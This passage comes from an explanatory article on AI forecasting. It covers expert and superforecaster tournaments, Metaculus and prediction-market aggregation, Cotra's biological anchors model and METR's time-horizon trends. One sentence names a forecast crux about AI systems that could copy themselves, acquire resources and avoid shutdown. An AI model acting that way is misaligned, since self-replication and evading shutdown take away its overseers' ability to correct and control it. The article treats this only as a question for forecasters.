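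The tournament had four stages. Participants began by forecasting alone and writing down their reasons. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, discussed the questions and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers put experts and superforecasters on the same teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts once more.

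The organisers could score short-run questions normally, but they couldn't pay participants for accuracy in the usual way on questions that close in 2100. For these distant questions, they asked participants to predict other participants' answers and rewarded those who came closest. They also offered prizes for persuasive explanations, to encourage arguments that a sceptic might accept.

The two groups remained far apart on AI. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

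This was surprising, because both groups had read the same arguments and had an incentive to take them seriously. They may not have engaged deeply enough, since participants had many questions to answer and AI was only one of the subjects. The disagreement may also have depended on some fact about the next few years, in which case their views would converge once it was known.

The institute tested these explanations in a follow-up published in 2024. It called the study an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants came from the two extremes. The "concerned" group, made up of AI experts, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups read the same material, talked at length, and looked for cruxes, questions that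 would close by 2030 and whose answers would change participants' minds about the risk by 2100.

The answer to a good crux must be uncertain and must matter to at least one side. If a sceptic would be terrified by an event but gives it a one-in-a-million chance, asking whether it will happen is unlikely to bring the groups together. One of the best cruxes the researchers found was whether, before 2030, an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of roughly 20. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

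More discussion didn't resolve the disagreement, and learning what happens by 2030 probably won't resolve most of it either. The groups were closer about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being in that time, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how quickly the world can change. The sceptics expected more delays and obstacles, and more time to respond, while the concerned group thought that building systems more capable than people could go badly wrong within decades.

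The study had only 22 participants, chosen because their views were extreme, so it can't show what divides experts in general. It also can't show which side is right. But it is evidence against the idea that the XPT gap exists simply because one group hadn't heard the arguments.

### A panel that answers every month

LEAP, the institute's current project, replaces the long debates with regular updates. Its panel includes about 339 experts, among them AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, and participants explain their answers in writing. The institute can reward accuracy on questions that close soon, but not on those about the second half of the century.

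In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the early rounds, including 1.7 million words of written reasons. They found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. The great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

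Each round, or wave, has a theme. Wave 4 was about AI research and development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the institute wrote that wave's questions around the possibility that using AI to improve AI could cause an explosion of capabilities.

In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 for the first time. It asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale that the forecaster Nate Silver invented. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

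Among people who answered both times, the average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Nearly three-quarters of these repeat respondents stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level. Level 8 remained the experts' most common choice for the likeliest outcome, and the share choosing it rose from 38% to 53%.

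The Forecasting Research Institute measured a change in the expected impact of AI, although it published these results as an update to AI timelines. It reported no earlier answers to the AGI question, so this wave doesn't show whether the experts' conditional median of 2050 had changed. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a slightly earlier median of 2047.

The superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts on a narrower question. The panel forecast when an AI system would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts expected AI to reach that success rate on 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, while the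 survey was still open.

In the XPT, superforecasters were far less worried than experts about extinction, but in LEAP they expect slightly faster AI progress than experts do. These results are compatible, since a person can expect AGI soon and still think extinction is very unlikely. The two projects' experts also shouldn't be treated as the same group, because the XPT recruited people who study catastrophic risks, while LEAP draws on a much wider range of professions.

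### Risks under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, returned to the subject of the XPT. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The table shows the median expert's chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years:

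| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is correct for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though both figures are very small. Under rapid progress, the median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

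These figures don't measure how much safer a government would make the world by slowing AI down. A world in which progress happens to be slow may differ in many other ways. For example, investment might have collapsed, or the technology might have turned out to be harder than people thought. A government that forced a slowdown would create a different situation, perhaps with other countries still making rapid progress. The institute claims only that the comparison partly identifies the extra risk from rapid progress.

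The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurs, will happen by 2031. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

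The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because the models had already been released, though a reader who saw only the headline question might reasonably have thought it did.

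### Forecasts of growth and work

Economists have reasons to be cautious about assuming that capable AI will transform the economy. Firms take time to reorganise, and tasks that machines can't do may hold back the rest. For a separate study in 2026, researchers therefore surveyed economists about AI's effects on growth, employment, wages and inequality, and about whether workers or the owners of capital would receive the gains. When identifying relevant economic work, they excluded papers that only used machine learning as a tool, since people can use it without studying how AI affects the economy.

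In Wave 10 (June and July 2026), LEAP asked its own panel about economic growth. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for the past two decades. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert expects them to grow by 5% in 2050 and gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

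A rise in annual growth from 2% to 5% would cut the time an economy takes to double from about 35 years to about 14. That is still a modest forecast for a world that has had machines able to match the best humans at mental and physical work for twenty years. The experts seem to expect something other than intelligence to limit growth, although the median doesn't show each expert's reasoning.

The median expert expected emerging and developing economies to grow by close to 6% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some panellists argued that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and remove the factory jobs through which poorer countries have usually developed.

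Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 after slow AI progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. But many panellists doubted that new treatments would matter most in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems already keep existing treatments from people who need them. The panel expected almost no change in life satisfaction. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whether AI progress was slow or rapid.

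## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Survey respondents and panel members give forecasts when a researcher asks for them, whereas anyone can join a forecasting platform or prediction market and change their forecast on any day. The published forecast can therefore change within hours of a new AI model's release, but it comes from whoever chose to take part and depends heavily on the rule that combines their forecasts.

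### Combining five forecasts

Suppose five people put the chance that AGI arrives by 2035 at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 20% and the mean is 31%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 25%. It converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), which here are 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.667 and 4. Multiplying the five odds gives 0.0039, and the fifth root of that is 0.33. Converting this back into a probability gives 0.33 ÷ 1.33, or about 25%.

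The methods differ most when somebody is very confident. Here is what happens if the fifth person goes higher than 80%:

| Fifth person's forecast | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 25% |
| 99% | 20% | 35% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 20% | 35% | 50% |

The median doesn't move, so a prankster can't distort it, but an expert who knows something the others don't can't improve it either. The mean makes sense if one of the five probably has the right view and nobody can tell which. Its squared error is also never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts.

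The argument for using odds is that 99% and 99.9% are very different claims. The first allows for being wrong one time in a hundred and the second one time in a thousand, yet changing an answer from one to the other barely changes the mean. Another advantage is that if all five people learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, which isn't true of the mean. But one reckless answer can pull the combined forecast to 50%, and an answer of 100% makes the calculation impossible. The method therefore suits a small team of careful forecasters better than a website that anyone can join.

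### The community prediction

For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It keeps each user's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and weights the nth forecast in proportion to e^√n, where e is about 2.72. With five forecasters, the oldest forecast gets 9% of the total weight and the newest gets 32%. The weighted median of the five forecasts above would be 40% if they arrived in rising order, with 80% last, and 10% if they arrived in falling order.

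On a popular question, a small number of active users decide the community prediction. Under the formula, roughly √N people have to update before the prediction changes substantially, where N is the number of forecasters. For a question with 1,900 forecasters, that is about 44 people, and the newest 60 or so forecasts hold half the weight. The total of 1,900 therefore greatly overstates how many people's opinions matter to the current prediction. The weighting lets the prediction change in response to news without letting any one person control it.

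On a question about a date, each user draws a probability curve by combining up to five bell-shaped components. Metaculus merges the users' curves, again giving more weight to recent ones, and publishes the median of the merged curve. The result needs the same caution as AI Impacts' averaged curves.

Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, so that the earliest forecasts don't influence later ones, and excludes bots from it by default. Until November 2024 it also calculated the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with better records. The weighting improved accuracy surprisingly little. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the community prediction. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a slightly larger gap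 across all questions, 0.122 against 0.127, and notes that the difference can matter more in some categories, including AI.

### How a market sets a price

Every Metaculus user gets one forecast per question. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who thought the site was greatly overestimating the chance that the cryptocurrency Tether would collapse in 2021. He could not back his view with a large bet, and he complained that a stranger's guess counted as much as an expert's judgement. The essay replies that giving each person one vote and taking the median keeps out people who would enter absurd numbers.

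A market lets people choose the size of their bets. Kalshi and Polymarket work like stock exchanges. If one person will pay 30 cents for a "yes" share and another will pay 70 cents for a "no" share, the exchange holds the combined dollar and pays it to the winner when the question closes. The displayed price comes from the latest trades and offers.

On Manifold, a trader can buy shares from a pool priced by a formula instead of waiting for another person to trade with. In a simple version, the pool starts with 100 yes shares and 100 no shares. The price of "yes" is the number of no shares divided by the total, so it starts at 50%. When a trader spends 20 units of currency on "yes", 20 shares of each kind are added to the pool, and the trader receives yes shares from it until the two numbers multiplied together are back at 10,000. The pool now has about 83 yes shares and 120 no shares, and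 the price is 59%. In a pool ten times as large, the same bet would move the price only to 51%.

A price is therefore a kind of average weighted by money. If traders bet to maximize the long-run growth of their wealth, the price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by each trader's wealth. Five equally rich traders with the forecasts above would settle at 31%. If the person who believes 80% has as much money as the other four together, the price would be about 49%. This weighting helps when good forecasters have won money from bad ones and can bet more, but it gives the same influence to someone who is merely rich and enthusiastic.

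Forecasters can also earn much more on prediction markets than on forecasting platforms. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of AI forecasters turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Human entrants to the Metaculus Cup shared $5,000.

### A bet that pays in 2040

Those gains depend on questions that close soon, because money in a long bet could be earning interest elsewhere. At 5% a year, a dollar grows to $1.98 in 14 years, so a share that is certain to pay one dollar in 2040 is worth only about 51 cents today. Even a trader who knew that AGI would arrive by then would earn less by buying the share at 60 cents than by leaving the money in the bank.

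Doubling the price doesn't correct for this, because even traders who disagree strongly may have no reason to bet. Suppose one trader thinks AGI by 2040 is 90% likely, another thinks it is 10% likely, and both plan to hold their shares until 2040 and care only about the money. A yes share is worth 0.9 × 51 cents, or about 45 cents, to the first trader, and a no share is worth the same to the second. Together they have to put up a dollar for two shares that are worth only about 91 cents to them, so they have no reason to bet at any price. They would trade only if one were almost certain of "yes" and the other almost certain of "no".

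The best answer to this objection is that real traders can sell early. Someone who expects other traders to take AGI more seriously soon can buy now and sell in six months. But the profit depends on those traders changing their minds, and they have the same weak incentives to correct a wrong price.

Interest can distort prices even when a bet lasts only a few months. In April 2025, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had a price of 5%. If the market had used real money, a trader who thought the true chance was 1% could have paid 95 cents for a "no" share worth 99 cents on average at the end of the year. That is an expected gain of about 4.2%, while 5% annual interest would have earned about 3.6% with no risk. Few people would make the bet for such a small difference, so the price may stay at 5% even if most traders think the event is much less likely.

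Betting on AI poses two further problems. Interest rates may rise if AI greatly speeds up economic growth, which would make waiting for a payout more expensive, and nobody will collect their winnings if AI causes a catastrophe. Metaculus users don't stake money, so only the second problem affects them. The community gives a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and anyone who gives a high probability and turns out to be right will never receive the points.

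### What platforms do about long waits

The most direct remedy is to pay interest on open positions. Kalshi has done this, as has Polymarket on some long-dated markets. If the exchange pays as much as a trader could earn elsewhere, the discount disappears. If it pays 4% when the outside rate is 5%, the certain share for 2040 is worth about 87 cents instead of 51. Manifold has instead tried lending users back part of the play money they have tied up.

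Another remedy is to ask about events that will happen sooner. By October 2026, 755 people on Metaculus had forecast the highest score any AI would reach by the end of the year on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. Their median was 96.5%. They would soon know whether they were right, but with scores so close to the maximum, they could learn very little about AGI from the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute had the same trouble when it looked for short-term questions that might settle its forecasters' dispute about AI risk.

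A platform can at least ask forecasters how the short-range and long-range questions are connected. Metaculus has conditional pairs, in which users forecast one event twice, once assuming that another event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. When it becomes clear which assumption was false, the site cancels the forecast based on it. A market would have to refund everyone who bet under that assumption. Alexander gives this as one reason conditional markets have spread slowly, the other being that they attract fewer customers than sports betting.

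Platforms can also pay people for their time instead of for the outcome. Metaculus hires Pro Forecasters for some clients' projects. Candidates from the site need at least 75 resolved questions across several subjects, a year of experience, and a history of explaining their forecasts clearly. Clients get written reasons as well as a number, and forecasters get paid before the questions resolve, which could be as late as 2040. But hourly pay doesn't reward accuracy on distant questions, so clients have to trust that forecasters who do well on questions that resolve soon will also do well on distant ones. It is also unclear whether a few experts are worth the price. A commenter on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* described the real choice as five very good people at $200 an hour or 200 anonymous users who will work for almost nothing, and said they had never seen good data on which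 is better for a fixed budget.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative applies several of these ideas to the needs of policymakers. It began in 2020 as Foretell, a Georgetown University project, and was renamed INFER before RAND took it over. Staff divide a broad policy concern, such as competition over advanced computer chips, into narrower questions that events will settle fairly soon. Volunteers and a smaller group of paid forecasters then give probabilities and explain them. This is more useful to an official than a general-interest market, because the questions start from a decision someone in government may have to make. The weak point is the choice of narrower questions, because the platform can score the answers but not the staff's judgement that those were the right questions to ask.

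### Few traders and self-selected users

A market needs enough people on both sides to correct mistakes, and long-range AI questions often don't have them. In April 2026, Manifold's copy of Metaculus's harder AGI question had about 23 traders, while nearly 2,000 people had forecast on the original. The copy's expected date was 2036, and the Metaculus median two months earlier was 2033. Much of that gap could be because Manifold shows an average, and a small chance of a very late date shifts an average more than a median.

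Some Metaculus questions also have few forecasters. Only 35 people had forecast economic growth five years after AGI, and only 14 had forecast deaths from infectious disease. These forecasts appear on the same list as the AGI dates and look just as official.

A large crowd helps only if its members make different mistakes. Metaculus says that individual biases tend to cancel out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". Its users choose to join the site and choose which questions to answer. The site describes them as often inspired by altruistic causes and lists AI and effective altruism among its main subjects. One of its co-founders, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI safety. People who dismiss the idea of AGI have little reason to forecast its date. This self-selection doesn't show that the community's dates are too early, but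 if they are, adding more similar users wouldn't correct them.

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* defends the site's crowd forecasts with results from elections, the early months of COVID-19 and annual forecasting contests. These results are good reasons to trust the crowd on questions about the next year. None of them tests a forecast as far ahead as the arrival of AGI, which the article names as one of the site's most-cited questions.

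### Forecasts that nobody has updated

By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast if the user doesn't confirm or change it within 10% of the question's lifetime. On a one-year question, that is about five weeks. The question about "weakly general AI" opened in January 2020 and closes in 2200, so under the default rule a forecast from the opening day would count for 18 years, until 2038.

The recency weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. Old forecasts are nearly irrelevant on a busy question, but if almost nobody updates for six months, the six-month-old forecasts keep most of the weight.

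On October 26, 2026, the community gave a 25% chance that the first weakly general AI would arrive by September 23, a date that had already passed. Some of those forecasts were probably stale. But the judges may decide well after the date that counts, so a forecaster could reasonably think that a system announced in the summer would turn out to qualify. That explanation is less convincing for a question about when a project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes will be launched to build AGI, because such a project would be hard to miss. The 91 people who answered gave a 25% chance that it would happen by July 10, 2026.

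### The two AGI questions since 2020

The forecast for the easier of Metaculus's two questions, about "weakly general AI", has fluctuated a lot. The table's dates for early 2020, 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*, which gives the first only approximately. The 2021 date comes from *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), and the rest are from Metaculus.

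| When people forecast | Median date | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | about 31 years |
| February 2021 | 2036 | about 15 years |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | about 20 years |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | about 2½ years |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2 years |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 1 year 8 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years |
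| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2 years 1 month |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months |

The median date changed most between 2022 and 2023, when it moved almost 17 years closer in about a year. For the next three years, forecasters kept placing the milestone roughly two years away. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved 16 months later, which makes the community appear less optimistic about AI progress.

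That conclusion would probably be wrong. In August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance by January 9, 2026, a 50% chance by April 19, 2027 and a 75% chance by June 5, 2030. Suppose a forecaster held exactly this view and learned only that no such system had appeared over the next eleven months. By late July 2026, about 36% of her original probability lay on dates that had passed. She has to drop that part and scale up the rest, so her new median is the date when her old curve reaches 68%, halfway between 36% and 100%. With straight lines between the published points, that date is in mid-2029.

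The community's median in July 2026 was August 2028, almost a year earlier than that of a forecaster who had simply watched time pass. By that comparison, the community had moved towards expecting faster progress, though old forecasts and a changing group of users could have affected the result. A forecast can move later just because time has passed without the event, so a later date alone isn't evidence that people expect slower progress.

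Metaculus forecasts for the harder question, about the "first general AI system", moved in a similar way. In 2020 the median date was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. It was January 2032 in December 2024 and April 2030 in February 2025. By February 2026 it had moved later again, to 2033, and in July 2026 it was October 2032.

By October 26, 2026, the median for the harder milestone was November 8, 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The median for the easier one, weakly general AI, was September 3, 2027, with a 75% chance by November 2029. In three months, the median had moved about two years closer for the harder milestone and almost a year closer for the easier one. The number of forecasters had barely changed, and a few dozen active users can cause such a move on questions of this size.

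The two dates also don't fit well with a third forecast. A separate group of 357 users expects the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counted from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for an AI that can pass the harder question's exams and assemble a model car. Adding medians gives only a rough answer, and both gaps are very uncertain. But anyone planning around several Metaculus questions should check that the answers are compatible, because a different group may have produced each one.

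The October dates may already be outdated, because several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier in November 2026, after a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median for an AI that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027.

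## Building a timeline model from trends

Lifland changed his date after he and his colleagues ran a new measurement through several models. A timeline model starts with a quantity that rises as AI improves, such as the amount of computation used in training. The modeller estimates how fast it is rising and how high it must get before AI reaches a given milestone, then calculates the date. Other people can check each step, which they can't do with most survey answers, and can see how far the date moves when they change one input.

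Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy measured AI progress by the amount of computation. Many newer models, including Lifland's, use METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate.

### Biological anchors

Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced AI in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

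Nobody could measure this, so she made several estimates from biology and called them anchors. The most important ones assume the AI needs roughly as much computing power as a human brain. The computation needed to train it then depends on how far ahead it must learn to plan. If it can learn from tasks that last seconds, developers can give it many attempts with little computation, but attempts at tasks that last years would need far more. Another anchor uses all the computation one brain does while a person grows up, and another uses the size of the human genome to guess how large the AI must be. The largest, the evolution anchor, counts the computation of all animals "from the earliest animals with neurons to modern-day humans", as *revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* puts it.

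Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it. She then forecast how much computation developers could afford, based on the growth in their spending and the falling price of a FLOP. She also allowed for better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less computation. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so forecasters multiply algorithmic efficiency by the amount of computation and call the result effective compute. The model's probability of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the total weight on the requirements that developers can afford by then. It reached 50% in the early 2050s.

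A simplified model shows which inputs matter most. Suppose transformative AI needs 10^35 FLOP, a trillion times as much as GPT-3. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold each year from 2020, it takes about 1.8 years to grow tenfold and 21.6 years to grow a trillionfold, which puts the date around 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold each year, the date is around 2032. Raising the requirement tenfold delays the first date by only 1.8 years and the second by about one year. An error in the growth rate compounds every year, so it can shift the date more than a large error in the requirement.

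### How the anchors model went wrong

Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The comparison draws on work by John Crox, who in 2025 used Epoch AI data to grade Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Davidson had kept similar growth rates but added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

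Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. That was a considerable success, because she made the forecast before companies started building today's enormous data centres. She didn't consider that developers would also train their models for longer. Her largest error was about algorithms. She expected them to become 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure is 200%, or a tripling. That difference accounts for a factor of about 2.3 in the threefold error, and faster growth in physical computation accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3.

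Her main source on algorithms was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra thought this might be too fast for transformative AI, because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow test with a clear score. She therefore assumed that the requirement would halve about every two and a half years.

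Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had found most of the simple improvements. The most advanced models still had much more room for improvement, so Cotra had adjusted the number in the wrong direction. She acknowledged that this part was weak and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component.

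The anchors attracted much of the criticism but mattered less. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors largely cancel out, so using only the one for a brain-sized AI that plans over hours or days barely changes the result. The blogger Nostalgebraist had come closer to the real problem when he argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. He thought the crucial guess was that computation would keep getting cheaper, but he also mentioned the algorithm forecast as a weak point.

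Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He expected AGI earlier than Cotra did because he thought researchers would discover a new way of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. No such method has appeared, but his view that 2050 was too late an estimate looks more plausible now than it did then.

When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, its forecast for AGI moved to 2030. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a success for the method, since 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect. But AGI hasn't arrived, so the corrected model has only matched other forecasts. Researchers can now check Cotra's growth rates against what happened, but not yet her estimate of how much computation would be enough.

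The model was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that it used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. If Cotra had used a range for the yearly gain, say 20% to 200%, the model would have given a much higher chance of early arrival and made it obvious which number needed more research.

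Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. In November 2026, commenting on an investigation of Anthropic by her colleagues at METR, she said it looked as though the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy (quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### Measuring a time horizon

Ordinary tests measure what an AI can do more directly than the amount of computation does, but their scores make poor trend lines because AI systems soon get nearly everything right. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores they can't compare with the old ones.

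METR measures every task by how long it takes people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR's first study combined three sets of tasks because no single set was suitable for testing both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and the best models of 2025. One set had 66 software tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds. Another had research problems on which experts can still be making progress after eight hours. METR recorded how long skilled people needed for the tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models released over six years.

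A model usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the model's results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself could take much more or less time.

The choice of success rate can greatly change how much progress a new model appears to show. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, a record horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate. At 80%, its horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An employer who needed reliable work would therefore have seen little change.

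METR's range for the 50% figure also extended above 20 hours, which it attributed to a shortage of test data. This problem grows as models improve. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

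### Extending the trend from 16 hours

In METR's original trend, based on models since 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth has been faster since 2024, and many forecasters now use a doubling time of about four months. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

Suppose a forecaster starts from tasks that take a person 16 hours and decides that AI could automate most coding once it can do tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings, which would take 28 months at four months each and 49 months at seven months each. Counting from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AI would reach the 2,000-hour mark in August 2028 or May 2030.

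The table also includes longer requirements, such as the 125 years that Lifland used for an automated coder (at an 80% success rate). The last column assumes that the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | 4 months, then 10% faster each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
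| 1 work-year | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months | 21 months |
| 3 work-years | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months | 24 months |
| 125 work-years | 13.9 | 56 months | 98 months | 31 months |

Tripling the requirement adds only about six months at the faster constant rate, because that is fewer than two extra doublings. The doubling time matters more. A requirement of one work-year with a seven-month doubling time gives almost the same date as a requirement of 125 work-years with a four-month doubling time.

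The forecast also depends on the success rate chosen. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about 3.1 hours, so reaching a work-year at that rate would take 9.3 doublings, or 37 months at four months each. That is nine months longer than the same calculation gives for a 50% success rate.

The 16-hour limit on reliable measurement makes the starting point uncertain, but this has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If the true horizon was 32 hours, the forecast date would be one doubling, or four months, earlier. The limit also prevents METR from telling whether newer models are still on the trend, and a change in the doubling time would move the date by years. Until METR has enough longer tasks, forecasters will have the least data on the current doubling time, which affects the date most.

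### Whose tasks the horizon describes

An AI's time horizon depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, the 50% horizon is about 20 times METR's figure. On tasks chosen at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon seems to be a half to a third of METR's figure. If the horizon doubles every four months, the 20-fold gap represents about 17 months of progress, and the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary company work represents four to six months.

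A constant gap delays the date by a few months but doesn't change the trend. Redwood Research thought the gap for company work didn't seem to be growing quickly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses newer information from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that it is growing quickly. He reports that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's real internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. He thinks tests favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them, while real work is messier.

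Naam's evidence tests the most important assumption behind using METR's measure to forecast changes at work, and it is more relevant to that assumption than another high score on METR's tasks. But it covers only four months at one company, which is too little to establish a new long-run trend.

Extrapolations have also underestimated progress. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours published figures for what AI would be able to do at the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he reports that AI had already exceeded them by October 2026. Second Thoughts cautions that many people took METR's first study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, although the study measured a limited range of tasks and provided little evidence about AGI.

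### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 included a version of this calculation. It extended METR's trend to the point where AI systems would become superhuman coders, able to do a company's coding much faster than its best engineer. It gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last.

Lifland and his colleagues had two arguments for that curve. An AI that can do everything a person can do has no maximum task length, so its horizon must be infinite, and a horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite. They also thought that extending tasks might require fewer new skills once the tasks are already long. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, while moving from one-minute to two-hour tasks may require learning to plan and recover from mistakes.

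Later in 2025, titotal published a critique of the model, arguing that the accelerating curve had little support in the data and matched earlier progress poorly. Several other curves fit the few available points about equally well but gave very different dates. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the choice of curve, although the simulations made it look as though it came mainly from evidence.

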